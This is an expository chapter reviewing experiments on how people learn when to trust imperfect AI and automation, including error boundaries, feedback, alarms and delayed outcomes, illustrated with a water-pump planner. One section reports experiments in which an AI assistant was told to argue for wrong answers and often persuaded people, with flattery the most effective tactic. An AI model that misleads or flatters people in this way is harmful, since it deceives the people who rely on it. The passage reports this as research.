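On average, workers came closer to the best possible score as the game went on, but learning could be uneven. For one worker, the machine, Marvin, failed on small circles of any colour. After losing money on a small red circle, she began to override Marvin on those but still accepted its advice on small blue ones. After further losses, she began to override it on blue ones too, but then made another mistake on a small red one. She then started treating all small circles alike and made no more mistakes. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45.

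Her first error shows why people learn slowly from examples alone. Even if she had known that the rule combined two features, a failure on a small red circle would have fitted three rules: small and red, small and circular, or red and circular. She settled on a rule narrower than the true one, which Bansal and colleagues called over-fitting. They called the opposite mistake over-generalising, as when a worker overrides Marvin on every small object.

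Workers scored less when Marvin's failures followed two conditions instead of one, and their scores generally fell as the number of visible features rose. But adding features to a single condition raised scores, even though it lengthened the rule describing when Marvin failed. Bansal and colleagues attributed this to the errors being more specific. Their results therefore support parsimony in the number of separate conditions, but not in the length of the rule.

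They then made Marvin's failures less regular. In two versions, Marvin failed only on objects that fitted the rule, on 85 per cent of them in one version and 70 per cent in the other. The share of workers who made the best choice still rose with practice, though more slowly. In another version, Marvin failed on 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the rule and on 15 per cent of those that did not. In that version, the share stayed close to half and barely improved.

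The reason is that a single outcome rules out less in each version. When Marvin always fails inside the rule and never outside it, one success on a small red square rules out "small and red". When Marvin sometimes succeeds inside the rule, successes no longer rule anything out, but each failure still eliminates every rule that doesn't cover that object. Once failures can also occur outside the rule, no single outcome eliminates any rule, and the worker has to compare failure rates across many objects. If the rule covered a quarter of the objects, about 35 per cent of the failures in this last version would fall outside it and point towards a wrong rule.

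The payoffs may also have contributed. In that version, a worker who knew the rule perfectly would have earned an average of only 1 cent for each recommendation she accepted when the rule did not apply, because the occasional loss of 16 cents would have cancelled most of her gains. She would have had little reason to accept Marvin's advice or to work out when she should. The experiment also had only 25 workers in each condition. Bansal and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying, but they may also have removed some who tried and never found the rule. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) noted that little research had compared different patterns of AI errors, so few other experiments can settle the question.

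### Patterns in random errors

An operator can also find a rule where there is none. Suppose the software errs at random, and the planner looks for something its first three errors have in common. She knows ten features of each pump, such as its maker and whether it stands indoors, and each feature divides the pumps into two equal groups. The chance that all three errors fall in the same group is one in four for any single feature. If the features are unrelated, she has a 94 per cent chance of finding such a coincidence in at least one of the ten. If she waits for ten errors, the chance falls to about 2 per cent, but software that is right 90 per cent of the time takes about a hundred recommendations to make that many.

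People may also explain irregular errors by inventing a motive. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) studied 21 chess club members who each played a full game with an AI partner. On every turn, one partner chose the type of piece and the other chose the move, and the player decided who did which. The AI was Maia, a chess program trained to predict human moves. The researchers kept it at the strength of an intermediate club player throughout but did not tell the players how strong it was.

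One player thought the AI's moves were getting "worse and worse" and became convinced it was playing badly on purpose. Another thought the contrast between its good and bad moves meant that it could choose well but sometimes chose not to. Both began to restrict what it could do. A program that imitates an average club player will make both good and bad moves without any change in its ability, so what the players saw can be explained without a motive. But they played only one game with one partner, and they gave these explanations in interviews after the game, when they already knew the result.

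### First encounters

Early cases can matter more than later ones. *Learning From the Slips of Others*, a paper on how the brain responds to machine errors, describes a "first failure effect", in which the first failure an operator sees strongly influences how they deal with the system afterwards. One of the chess players said his whole strategy of limiting the AI's options came from an early move that lost him a knight.

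*Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) examined what happens when people see a system's strengths or its weaknesses first. The researchers gave 110 students a tool that searched thirty cooking videos for an activity and sorted them into matches and non-matches. The students used it to check whether kitchen staff were following a list of rules, such as a limit on how many days a week they could use pineapples. Four of the rules concerned things the tool recognised well, such as carrots, and four concerned things it often got wrong, such as pineapples. Some students started with the tool's strengths and the others with its weaknesses.

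The students who saw the tool's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes about the rules. But they later underestimated how accurately it recognised the items it was good at, and they were less confident in those estimates than the students who saw its strengths first. The order made no detectable difference to estimates for the items it was bad at. Nourani and colleagues concluded that the students who saw strengths first had relied on the tool too much, while those who saw weaknesses first had relied more on themselves.

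So the group with the less accurate beliefs about the tool's strengths did the job better. This was possible because a student who distrusted the tool could watch the video. The same unwarranted distrust would be expensive for the planner, who pays £400 for each check.

Neither group learned the error boundary well. At the end, the students looked at still images from the videos and predicted whether the tool would match each one to a given search. They were right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Half the students had seen explanations of the tool's answers, which made them more confident in their predictions but no more accurate.

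In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues found much weaker effects of order in two experiments with 713 people. Participants saw blurred photographs in which a fictitious AI system had drawn a box meant to mark a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In one experiment, the system placed 60 per cent of the boxes correctly overall, but most of its errors came in the first half for some participants and in the second half for others.

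The order of errors had a clear effect only when the system misplaced its box on a difficult photograph. In these cases, the boxes of participants who had seen more errors early overlapped the system's by 19 per cent on average, compared with 24 per cent for those who had seen more errors late. This suggests that early errors made participants slightly less willing to follow the system when they were unsure. Both groups rated its accuracy and trustworthiness almost identically. In the other experiment, the system's accuracy differed between groups in the first session, and participants were then told that it had been updated. In the second session, the groups agreed with it equally often, perhaps because they had started afresh after the update.

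These results conflict less than they seem to. The errors in the face experiments fell equally on easy and difficult photographs, so the system had no weak area for participants to discover, although order could still change their general impression of it. Participants could also usually see whether a box was in the right place. An early impression can do more harm when people cannot easily check the machine's answer, and when the cases they see first are unlike the rest. Neither study shows that early cases always outweigh late ones, and the latest outcomes often count for more in estimates of overall reliability.

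### Errors on easy cases

Suppose pump 7 screeched for a week before it seized, and everyone in the building knew it was about to fail, but the software did not predict it. The planner might reasonably doubt whether software that missed such an obvious fault could be right about anything harder.

Experimenters have studied this reaction by asking people to detect targets with an automated aid. In one experiment, the aid missed targets either on trials that people found easy or on trials they found difficult. Another experiment also varied whether the aid missed targets or raised false alarms. Errors on the easy trials undermined trust in the aid. *Learning From the Slips of Others* suggests that this is because an error stands out more when the operator could easily have done the task herself.

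Some people may also believe that a machine either works perfectly or doesn't work at all, which researchers call an all-or-none belief. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring attitudes to automation, reports earlier evidence that such beliefs predict how far trust falls after an error, whereas high expectations alone do not. People who hold these beliefs find it hard to explain away an obvious mistake.

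Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, proposed that people judge an AI system by how difficult a task would be for a human, so they think worse of a system that fails at something humans find easy and better of one that succeeds at something humans find hard. In their laboratory experiments, this habit distorted people's beliefs predictably and could lead them to make poor decisions about whether to use the AI.

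Whether the habit misleads depends on how often a good machine fails on cases that people find easy. Suppose the planner thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the software is poor, and that poor software would misjudge 30 per cent of screeching pumps. If good software would misjudge only 1 per cent of them, one such error should raise her estimate of the chance that the software is poor from 10 to 77 per cent. If good software would misjudge 10 per cent of them, as it does other pumps, the same error should raise her estimate only to 25 per cent, even though the pump is just as easy for a human to judge.

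Among people, the steep revision is often justified because skills tend to build on one another. Someone who cannot add will probably struggle with long division. The same reasoning is safer for a machine that uses the same information as a person and processes it in a similar way. Maia learned from human games and makes human-like errors, so a chess player has some reason to judge it like another player.

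The water company's software reads only motor current and temperature, so it may miss every fault that begins with a noise and still catch overheating days before a fitter would notice. Missing the screech is then good evidence that it will miss other noisy faults that have not yet affected either reading, but weak evidence about the rest. If a broken temperature sensor caused the error instead, the planner should expect trouble with every fault that the software detects by temperature, including silent ones. Either way, she learns more from asking which other cases share the cause of the error than from asking how stupid the error was.

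Impressive successes can mislead in the same way, and they may be more dangerous because they encourage an operator to stop checking. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) gives examples involving large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. One model calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed a basic arithmetic question. Another correctly answered a problem about the positions of players in a football team but failed a very similarly worded one. In each case, people who had seen the correct answer became more confident that the model would also answer the other question correctly. Newer models may well pass these tests, but the inference would be just as unsafe wherever their strengths and weaknesses differ from what people expect.

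### Testing a machine on purpose

Operators can seek out informative cases. On turns with an obvious move, some of the chess players chose a role to see what the AI would do. One player, with a piece under threat, let the AI choose the type of piece to move, "to see if it knows to move" the threatened piece to safety. The result of such a test is easy to judge because the player already knows the right answer, and the risk is low because the player can still choose the actual move.

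An operator also learns more when a machine fails an easy question than when it passes one. On the planner's figures, one failure could raise the chance that the software is poor from 10 to 77 per cent, but one success would lower it only to 7 or 8 per cent. The operator also learns almost nothing from a pass about where the machine fails on harder cases.

To find an error boundary, an operator needs cases that distinguish between the remaining explanations. The worker who saw Marvin fail on a small red circle had to take whatever objects came down the line next. If she had been able to choose them, and had known that the rule joined two features and had no exceptions, she could have asked for a small blue circle. A failure would have shown that the rule was "small and circular". If Marvin had succeeded, she could have used a small red square to find out which of the other two rules was right.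 These two tests could have replaced dozens of rounds, although she would have had to repeat each one many times if the boundary had been stochastic.

Nargund and colleagues could not tell how much the players gained from their tests. The players changed roles on 405 of 1,167 moves, and the quality of play was lower on those turns, but they switched for many reasons, including time pressure and fear of a blunder. Testing was also easier for them than for many operators, because a chess player can see at once whether an obvious move is good. The planner could compare the software's advice on two pumps that differ only in age, but she would have to pay a fitter to open both to find out whether the advice was right.

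## When the correct answer is missing or seen only sometimes

If the planner never pays a fitter to open the pumps that the software recommends leaving alone, she can follow its advice for months without finding out whether most of it was right. People who ask AI assistants questions are often in the same position, because they tend to ask about things they do not already know. They still form opinions of the assistant, but without the correct answers they have to base those opinions on something else, such as their prior expectations or how often the assistant agrees with them.

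### Advisers that are always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) tested whether people can recognise a bad assistant when nobody tells them the right answers. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, each in a separate text conversation of up to five minutes, and answered each one again afterwards.

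The experimenters told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the experimenters recorded how often participants changed their answer to agree with it.

In the first experiment, 123 undergraduates saw the correct answer after each conversation. The final conversation was about a question they had been so unsure of that the experimenters expected about 40 per cent of them to switch by chance. 95 per cent adopted the assistant's answer if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, compared with 61 per cent if it had been wrong in all four. In the second experiment, another 128 undergraduates followed the same procedure without seeing any correct answers, and about nine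 in ten adopted the assistant's answer whether it had always been right or always been wrong.

These two experiments took place at different times, so the participants might have differed in other ways. For the third experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore randomly assigned 420 undergraduates to see the correct answers or not. They also made the assistant's last task much harder by having it always argue for a wrong answer to the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 per cent on average). Some participants had conversations, as before, and others saw only a one-line message that named an answer.

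The table shows the percentage of participants who adopted the assistant's answer to the final question.

| Experiment | Saw correct answers | Assistant always right before | Right half the time | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 95 | 80 | 61 |
| Second | No | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| Third, conversations | Yes | 67 | not tested | 21 |
| Third, conversations | No | 38 | not tested | 48 |
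| Third, one-line messages | Yes | 25 | not tested | 6 |
| Third, one-line messages | No | 19 | not tested | 16 |

Only 97 people in the third experiment had conversations without feedback. The gap between 38 and 48 per cent could easily be chance (p = 0.35), so it is not evidence that a bad assistant does better than a good one when nobody checks its answers. Feedback did change how much the assistant's record mattered (p < 0.001). Feedback made a similar difference with one-line messages, so people did not need a conversation to learn from the record.

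Feedback showing that a system is usually right also makes people more likely to follow it when it is wrong. Two-thirds of the participants who had seen the assistant proved right four times gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of to follow its wrong advice, compared with 38 per cent of those who had an equally good assistant but no feedback.

Participants without feedback showed some ability to tell right arguments from wrong ones. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them, it changed their minds 81 per cent of the time if it was arguing for the right answer and 48 per cent if it was arguing for the wrong one. People whose assistant was always wrong therefore rejected about half of its arguments, yet they entered the final conversation with no detectable reluctance to follow it. The second experiment produced the same pattern,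 and participants there even rated the always-wrong assistant as having been wrong more often than the always-right one, 4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale.

Jones and colleagues suggested that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs a further test. The second experiment also allows a more charitable reading, because participants knew so little about the final question that even an adviser they doubted might have seemed better than a guess.

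That reading does not fit the third experiment. A person who is 95 per cent sure of one of two answers, and who judges an adviser only by its record, should switch only if they think the adviser is right more than 95 per cent of the time. Hardly anyone who had just rejected half of the assistant's arguments could have thought that. The arguments themselves probably changed people's minds, since 42 per cent of participants followed the assistant after a conversation and only 17 per cent after a one-line message. Across all the experiments, flattery predicted success better than any other tactic. But the experimenters did not assign it at random, and the assistant may have flattered people who were already changing their minds.

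In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, 263 adults took advice from either an AI assistant or another participant, and all of them saw the correct answers. In first disagreements, before the adviser had any record, participants followed the AI's advice 83 per cent of the time and the human's 50 per cent. The AI's figure was 90 per cent after four correct answers, which was not a statistically clear rise, and 55 per cent after a mixed record. They concluded that people's trust in these assistants starts high and that bad results lower it more than good results raise it.

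Under the Beta-Bernoulli rule, an operator who sees no successes and no failures keeps her prior belief, p0. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) showed the harm this can do in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. Their participants read transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person, and guessed which one was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guess for each transcript and could switch to it.

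Some participants got advice from an AI that was right about only one transcript in five. Those who did not know this were less accurate than they had been on their own, but those who knew it were not. An AI that was right three times in five improved people's accuracy whether or not they knew how good it was. Bhattacharya and colleagues traced the harm to people's expectations, which were too high for the less accurate AI and about right for the more accurate one.

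### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

Earlier experiments had found that people can judge advisers without feedback. In one from 2000, which Jones and colleagues describe, Yaniv and Kleinberger asked people to date historical events and gave them advice as a best guess and a range. They thought participants could have picked up several clues. For the signing of the US constitution, a range from 1100 to 2020 shows that the adviser has little idea. A guess of 1450 is absurd to anyone who knows roughly when the United States began, and a guess of 1778 may fit something the participant half remembers. An adviser who only chooses between two answers reveals much less, because the wrong answers don't differ in how much ignorance they show.

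Even so, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, found signs that people could judge advisers who made only two-way choices. They showed 46 people two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and asked which box had more. Participants answered, rated their confidence, heard a recorded adviser's opinion, and answered again. The experimenters adjusted the difficulty so that each participant was right about 71 per cent of the time.

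Each participant met each of four advisers a hundred times. Two advisers were right 80 per cent of the time and two 60 per cent. In each pair, one adviser was always right when she sounded sure. The other sounded sure just as often, but her confidence was unrelated to her accuracy. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. The other half heard no tone, but everyone saw their overall score after each block of 50 trials.

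The participants without feedback moved their answers further towards the more accurate advisers (p = 0.01). They also gave those advisers higher trust ratings, though this difference was less clear (p = 0.07). Pescetelli and Yeung found no reliable difference between the groups with and without feedback, but with only 23 people in each group, they could have missed a moderate one.

Their explanation is that people use their own answers as a stand-in for the truth. If a participant is right with probability a and the adviser with probability b, and their mistakes are independent, the formula for the planner's error-prone fitter also gives their rate of agreement:

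ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If the participant is right 71 per cent of the time, she will agree with the 80 per cent accurate adviser on 63 per cent of trials and with the 60 per cent accurate adviser on 54 per cent. A gap of 20 points in accuracy becomes a gap of about 8 points in agreement. After a hundred trials with each adviser, roughly one participant in ten would find that the less accurate adviser had agreed with her at least as often as the more accurate one.

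Treating agreement as accuracy would also keep this participant from discovering that an adviser was more than 71 per cent accurate, because she would agree with even a perfect adviser only 71 per cent of the time. Pescetelli and Yeung proposed that people get around this limit by giving more weight to the answers they are sure of. If she is 95 per cent sure and the adviser disagrees, the adviser is probably wrong, but she learns very little from a disagreement when she is only 55 per cent sure. Over time she can notice that a good adviser agrees with almost everything she is sure of and differs from her mainly when she is guessing. Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment could not show whether people weight agreement by confidence, because a simple count of agreements would have ranked the advisers in the same order.

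This mechanism may explain why participants in the AI experiments learned so little without feedback. In the first two experiments, they answered about 49 per cent of the 30 questions correctly. At that accuracy, the formula gives 49 per cent agreement with an adviser who is always right and 51 per cent with one who is always wrong. Confidence would hardly have helped them tell the two apart, because 45 per cent of the answers people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong.

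The experimenters had also balanced the first four conversations. Each was about a question the participant had answered confidently, and two of the four answers were right and two wrong. The assistant agreed with two answers and disagreed with two, so an assistant that was always right agreed with the participant exactly as often as one that was always wrong. Jones and colleagues recognised that this could have blocked learning. Their results show that people cannot reliably judge an adviser from its arguments when its agreement with them doesn't indicate whether it is right. Someone who asks an assistant about her own trade has a better chance of judging it, because her confident answers there are usually right.

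In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) examined the same habit with machine advice. In three randomized experiments, people decided whether to rely on a model when they knew little or nothing about its performance. Whether the model agreed with them on cases they felt sure about affected how much they relied on it. This effect depended partly on how confident they were in the cases where they and the model disagreed, and it changed once they learned the model's overall performance.

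Agreement misleads most when the operator and the machine make the same mistakes. Suppose the planner judges pumps by eye and is right 80 per cent of the time. One product is right 90 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent of hers, so they will agree on 74 per cent of pumps. The supplier of a second product built it from her past decisions, and it reproduces her judgements exactly, including her mistakes. It is therefore right only 80 per cent of the time but agrees with her on every pump. If she chooses by agreement, she will buy the worse product and feel entirely confident in it.

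Confidence makes this worse if she is sure of some of her mistakes, because the second product will agree with her about those pumps. Pescetelli and Yeung pointed out that people who judge advisers by agreement will overrate those who share their biases. They reported that when advisers' errors matched participants' own, trust without feedback differed in predictable ways from trust with feedback. Users who judge by agreement would also overrate an AI assistant that tends to agree with them, however often they are wrong.

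### Operators who stop using a system

Selective feedback can be accurate and immediate, but it arrives only after certain choices. For example, a driver who uses her new car's automatic parking sees at once whether it has parked well, but when she parks the car herself, she doesn't learn how the system would have done.

Suppose she and many other drivers give up on the system if it fails on either of the first two attempts. If it works 80 per cent of the time, 20 per cent of drivers will see it fail on the first attempt. Another 16 per cent (0.8 × 0.2) will see it succeed and then fail. So 36 per cent of drivers will abandon the system, and they will never see the later successes that would have changed their minds.

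| Reliability of the system | Drivers who give up within two attempts |
|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 19 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 36 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 75 per cent |

Drivers can underestimate the system on average without making any mistake in reasoning. Suppose they all follow the Beta-Bernoulli rule with an accurate prior belief of 0.8 and a weight of 2. Those who see a failure first will stop with an estimate of 0.53, and those who see a success and then a failure will stop at 0.65. Those who carry on will settle close to 0.8. The average belief will therefore be about 0.72, although everyone started with the right number and saw accurate feedback.

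When operators learn about a system only by using it, the errors that persist are mostly underestimates. A driver who overrates a poor system will keep using it, see it fail and lower her estimate, but one who underrates a good system will stop using it and see nothing that would raise hers. The organisation theorists Jerker Denrell and James March called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. Gao and Lee's 2006 model of reliance on automation contains the same loop, in which operators choose between automatic and manual control by comparing their trust in the machine with their confidence in themselves, and the choice affects what they learn about the machine next.

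If drivers instead tried the system five times and gave up only if it failed at least three times, only 6 per cent would abandon the 80 per cent system. But they would also have to sit through five attempts by a bad system, which may be tolerable in an empty car park and unacceptable in an operating theatre.

Selective feedback therefore tends to leave operators with too little trust. An operator who sees outcomes only while she uses a machine may stop using it after one early disappointment, and she then sees nothing that could improve her opinion of it. With no feedback at all, operators can instead trust a machine too much, because someone who expects it to be excellent has no reason to change her mind. Many experiments cannot show how selective feedback keeps trust low. In the vessel experiments, for example, students saw whether the adviser had been right even when they rejected its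 advice, so they could keep learning about an adviser they had stopped following.

In *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021) simulated an operator whose experience depends on her choices. She searched overhead pictures for a red circle and could ask either of two assistants for help. One was automated, pointed to a location immediately and was right 70 per cent of the time. The other was a human commander who was always right but took five seconds to answer.

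The simulation stored each trial as a record of the cues on the screen, the assistant chosen and the result. Before each choice, it combined the results of similar past trials, giving more weight to recent and frequent ones, to predict how long the search would take with each assistant, and it picked the one with the shorter predicted time. If it chose the commander, it stored no new result for the automated assistant.

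Lebiere and colleagues then added enough extra failures to lower the automated assistant's reliability to about 63 per cent. They either spread these failures over all 143 trials or packed about the same number into the first third. When the screen showed only the age of the assistant's data, the simulated operator chose the commander on 28 per cent of trials if there were no extra failures, 40 per cent if they were spread out and 49 per cent if they came early. Failures packed into the middle third did about as much harm as failures spread throughout. This suggests that early failures did more damage because the simulated operator had few good experiences to set against them, not because they came close together.

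The simulation never abandoned the automated assistant altogether, because random variation in its memory sometimes led it to try the option that had looked worse. People may be less willing to return to such an option. The researchers built the simulation to match data from 16 people but left its predictions about early failures for later experiments to confirm.

Operators can also cut off their own feedback if they stop looking. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues asked people to identify the dominant colour in a display with help from an automated aid. For one group, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent over 300 trials. The Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab, which ran the study, reported that this group's trust fell throughout, even after the aid became perfect.

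Participants received no direct feedback on the aid's performance. They could have noticed the improvement by comparing its recommendations with what they saw, since the two should have matched more and more often. The lab suggested that participants learned from the aid's early failures to ignore it, and then stopped checking whether it was getting better. That would be another form of the driver's problem, in which the operator no longer looks at the evidence in front of her. But the lab proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and the study did not test it by, for example, tracking where participants looked.

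### What alarms and silences teach

Feedback from a warning system is selective in a different way, because an alarm gives operators a reason to check that silence doesn't. In an example from Schuler's *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), a system classifies 100 cases, 40 of which contain something it should detect. It raises an alarm in 56 and stays silent in the other 44.

| | Something to detect | Nothing to detect | Correct |
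|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 32 | 24 (false alarms) | 57 per cent |
| Silence | 8 (misses) | 36 | 82 per cent |

The system is right in 68 per cent of cases overall, but its accuracy when it gives an alarm differs from its accuracy when it doesn't. An operator needs a separate belief about each, and she gets very different evidence for them.

Suppose these are 100 of the water company's pumps, and an alarm is a recommendation to overhaul. If the planner follows every recommendation, the fitters open 56 pumps and find worn bearings in 32. She correctly learns that the alarms are right 57 per cent of the time. The other 44 pumps keep running. Suppose a worn pump has a one in four chance of seizing before the next check, and a sound pump never seizes. Of the eight worn pumps the software missed, only two will seize. She will think the software was right about 42 of the 44, or 95 per cent, when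 the true figure is 82 per cent.

Now suppose she has stopped believing the alarms and leaves all 56 pumps running. Only eight of the 32 worn ones will seize. The other 48 pumps will keep running, so their alarms will look false, and the software's warnings will seem to be right 14 per cent of the time instead of 57. Because worn pumps rarely break down visibly, the software seems more accurate than it is when it gives no alarm, and less accurate than it is when its alarms are ignored. A planner who ignores alarms will therefore keep seeing what look like good reasons to ignore them.

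She can avoid this if she can see the raw data behind an alarm, such as a photograph, a video feed or the equipment itself. She can then check whether the alarm is genuine, rather than having to either obey it or wait for a disaster. Schuler describes four experiments, published by Manzey and colleagues in 2014, in which people ran a simulated chemical plant while doing a second task. Across the experiments, the proportion of genuine alarms ranged from 10 to 90 per cent.

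When most alarms were false and participants could not check them, they ignored many, which researchers call the cry wolf effect. When they could check the alarms against the raw data, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took more effort. But they began ignoring alarms again when their second task became more demanding. These experiments show that people will often check alarms if they can and have time. They measured what participants did, so they do not show that those with access to the raw data had more accurate beliefs.

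When operators do see outcomes, they seem able to learn about alarms and silences separately. In one of Schuler's experiments, 125 people looked for threats in images while doing a tracking task, and received feedback after every trial. They adjusted their response to alarms according to how often the alarms were right, and did the same for silences.

Schuler reviews a 2007 experiment by Dixon and colleagues in which an aid's misses changed how people behaved when it was silent, but false alarms changed how they responded to both alarms and silence. False alarms may have the broader effect because they interrupt people and so damage their opinion of the whole system, whereas people may barely notice a miss.

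The balance of evidence also depends on how common the faults are. Schuler notes that experimenters usually make hazards much more common than they are at work. The system in the table detects 80 per cent of worn pumps and stays silent on 60 per cent of sound ones. If those rates stay the same but only 40 pumps in 1,000 are worn, it will raise 32 genuine alarms and 384 false ones, so only 8 per cent of its alarms will be right. An operator who saw that record might decide the software had got worse, even though only the number of worn pumps had changed.

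When the software does not flag a pump, it would now be right 99 per cent of the time, with eight misses among 584 pumps. To learn what kinds of pump it misses, the planner would have to open an average of 73 unflagged pumps to find each one. At £400 an inspection, each example would cost about £29,000. She could instead leave the pumps running until the worn ones seize, but by then she may have changed the oil, replaced a sensor and installed a new version of the software.

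## Learning from outcomes that arrive late

Jones and colleagues pointed out that people who act on an AI assistant's advice about money, diet or careers may wait a long time for the result, which makes it hard to learn from. After a long delay, an operator may not connect the outcome to her earlier action, and she may have made other decisions in the meantime that could also explain it.

Delay and multiple possible causes can each occur without the other. A man who starts a new medicine on Monday and develops a rash on Friday may not connect the two, even if he changed nothing else that week. A cook who adjusts eight ingredients in a stew and tastes it a minute later knows that she caused the result, but not which adjustment was responsible. The planner who waits six months to see how a pump performs has both problems.

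### Why delay hides a connection

In 1989, the psychologists Shanks, Pearson and Dickinson tested how long an outcome could be delayed before people stopped connecting it to their action. Participants pressed the space bar and judged how strongly it made a triangle light up on the screen. Each press had a 75 per cent chance of lighting the triangle, which never lit up otherwise. The delay ranged from zero to 16 seconds, and the longer it was, the weaker people judged the connection to be. Buehner and May (2009) recounted in *Causal Induction from Continuous Event Streams* that people no longer detected the connection once the delay exceeded two seconds.

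One explanation is that events further apart in time leave a weaker link in memory. Another is that people expect a computer to respond immediately, so they do not look for a late effect. Shanks and his colleagues raised this second possibility, and later experiments supported it. Buehner and May (2002), in *Knowledge mediates the timeframe of covariation assessment in human causal induction*, found that delays did less harm when the task's background story led people to expect them, and less still when the instructions mentioned the time involved.

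The key-pressing task may also have exaggerated the problem. Buehner and May (2003), in *Rethinking temporal contiguity and the judgement of causality*, argued that when people can press whenever they like, a delay also weakens the evidence they see. For example, if someone presses once a second and the light comes on four seconds after each press, it will come on close to a later press that did not cause it.

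In their 2009 experiments, Buehner and May therefore had people watch a film instead, in which a tank drove across a military training range and rolled over disks on the ground. Some of the disks set off an explosion, either at once or after two or five seconds. The researchers told viewers that unseen aircraft might also be bombing the tank, but explosions happened only after the tank had crossed a disk.

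In the first experiment, 23 volunteers rated how strongly the disks caused or prevented explosions. Their ratings fell as the delay grew. They also judged explosions to be less likely when the tank rolled over a disk and more likely when it did not, which suggests that they were attributing explosions caused by the disks to the aircraft. Participants who had read that the disks might be landmines, which explode on contact, rated some of the delayed disks as slightly protective on average.

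Buehner and May acknowledged that the questions about likelihood were ambiguous. Five seconds after crossing a disk, the tank is no longer on it, so a participant could truthfully report an explosion "without" a disk and still believe the disk had caused it. But this ambiguity does not explain why people also rated the disks as weaker causes.

Other participants had read that the disks might be sensors that summoned a missile from several miles away. Those whose first film had a five-second delay gave nearly accurate ratings throughout the experiment. The story did not help those whose first film showed immediate explosions, apparently because seeing the disks work instantly overrode what they had read.

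A second experiment tried to rule out the aircraft as a cause of the explosions. Some participants first watched a minute of film in which the tank met no disks and nothing exploded, which was evidence that nobody was bombing it. Those who then saw delayed explosions later rated delayed disks as highly as immediate ones. The extra minute did not have this effect on participants who saw immediate explosions first.

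In a third experiment, 24 people watched films with 16, 24 or 32 disks. They rated immediate disks at 60 out of 100 on average and delayed ones at 31, and longer films did not raise the ratings of delayed disks. If delay only weakened the link that each explosion left in memory, more explosions should have made up for it. The result makes more sense if people assign each explosion to a cause as it happens, because someone who blames the aircraft for the first late explosion will probably blame them for the next one too. The experiment was small, so it could have missed a modest benefit from longer films.

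These delays lasted only seconds, but people can connect events that are much further apart. Gardeners, for example, know that seeds sown in spring produce flowers in summer. Making the connection seems to depend on whether the delay people expect matches the real one, and an operator's expectation is part of her mental model of the machine.

Suppose the water company's software recommends a different oil, which will reduce wear from the third month. If the planner expects a result within a month, she will see none and decide that the advice was useless. When the pumps start to run better in the autumn, she may credit the cooler weather, and her mistake about timing will have led her to false beliefs about both the software and the weather.

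She could wait longer for an effect, but she would then have more unrelated events to rule out. Suppose that power cuts trip the pumps at random, once every 50 days on average. The chance of at least one power cut within a day of an oil change is 2 per cent, but within 30 days it is 45 per cent. She would also have made more decisions of her own in the meantime.

### When earlier decisions come back

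The beer game, a simulation of a supply chain, shows how badly people can misread the delayed results of their own decisions. Players order beer from a supplier and try to keep enough in stock to meet demand, but each order takes time to arrive. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) reported that players' orders and stocks swung widely, and that players took too little account of beer they had ordered but not yet received.

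Sterman compared this mistake to ordering dinner in a restaurant by a simple rule: if you are still hungry when the waiter passes, order a meal. You would keep ordering until the first plate arrived, and the table would soon be covered in dinners. He described a more sensible way to order as

order = L + a(S* − S) + b(P* − P)

Here L is the amount the player expects to sell, S is her current stock and S* is the stock she wants. P is the amount already on order, and P* is the amount she needs on order to keep deliveries steady. The numbers a and b set how much of the gap in stock and the gap in orders, respectively, she tries to close at once. If the result is negative, she orders nothing. For a player who ignores the beer already on order, b is zero.

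A shopkeeper sells 10 cases a week, wants 40 in stock, and waits four weeks for each delivery. In week 1, a broken fridge ruins 20 cases. Each week, she counts her stock after the delivery and the week's sales, then orders enough to replace those sales and close the whole gap to her target (a = 1). The table shows her stock if she ignores what is on order (b = 0) and if she counts it in full (b = 1).

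| Week | 1 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 15 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores beer on order | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Counts beer on order | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

In each of the first four weeks, the shopkeeper who ignores orders already on their way sees that she is 20 cases short and orders 20 extra. The 80 extra cases then arrive over four weeks. She stops ordering, and ten weeks later she is running out again. Her customers have bought 10 cases every week, but she could easily believe that demand had collapsed and then surged.

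Most of Sterman's players attributed the swings to outside events, when their own orders had caused them. He suggested that this belief kept them from learning, because a player who blames her customers has no reason to examine how she orders.

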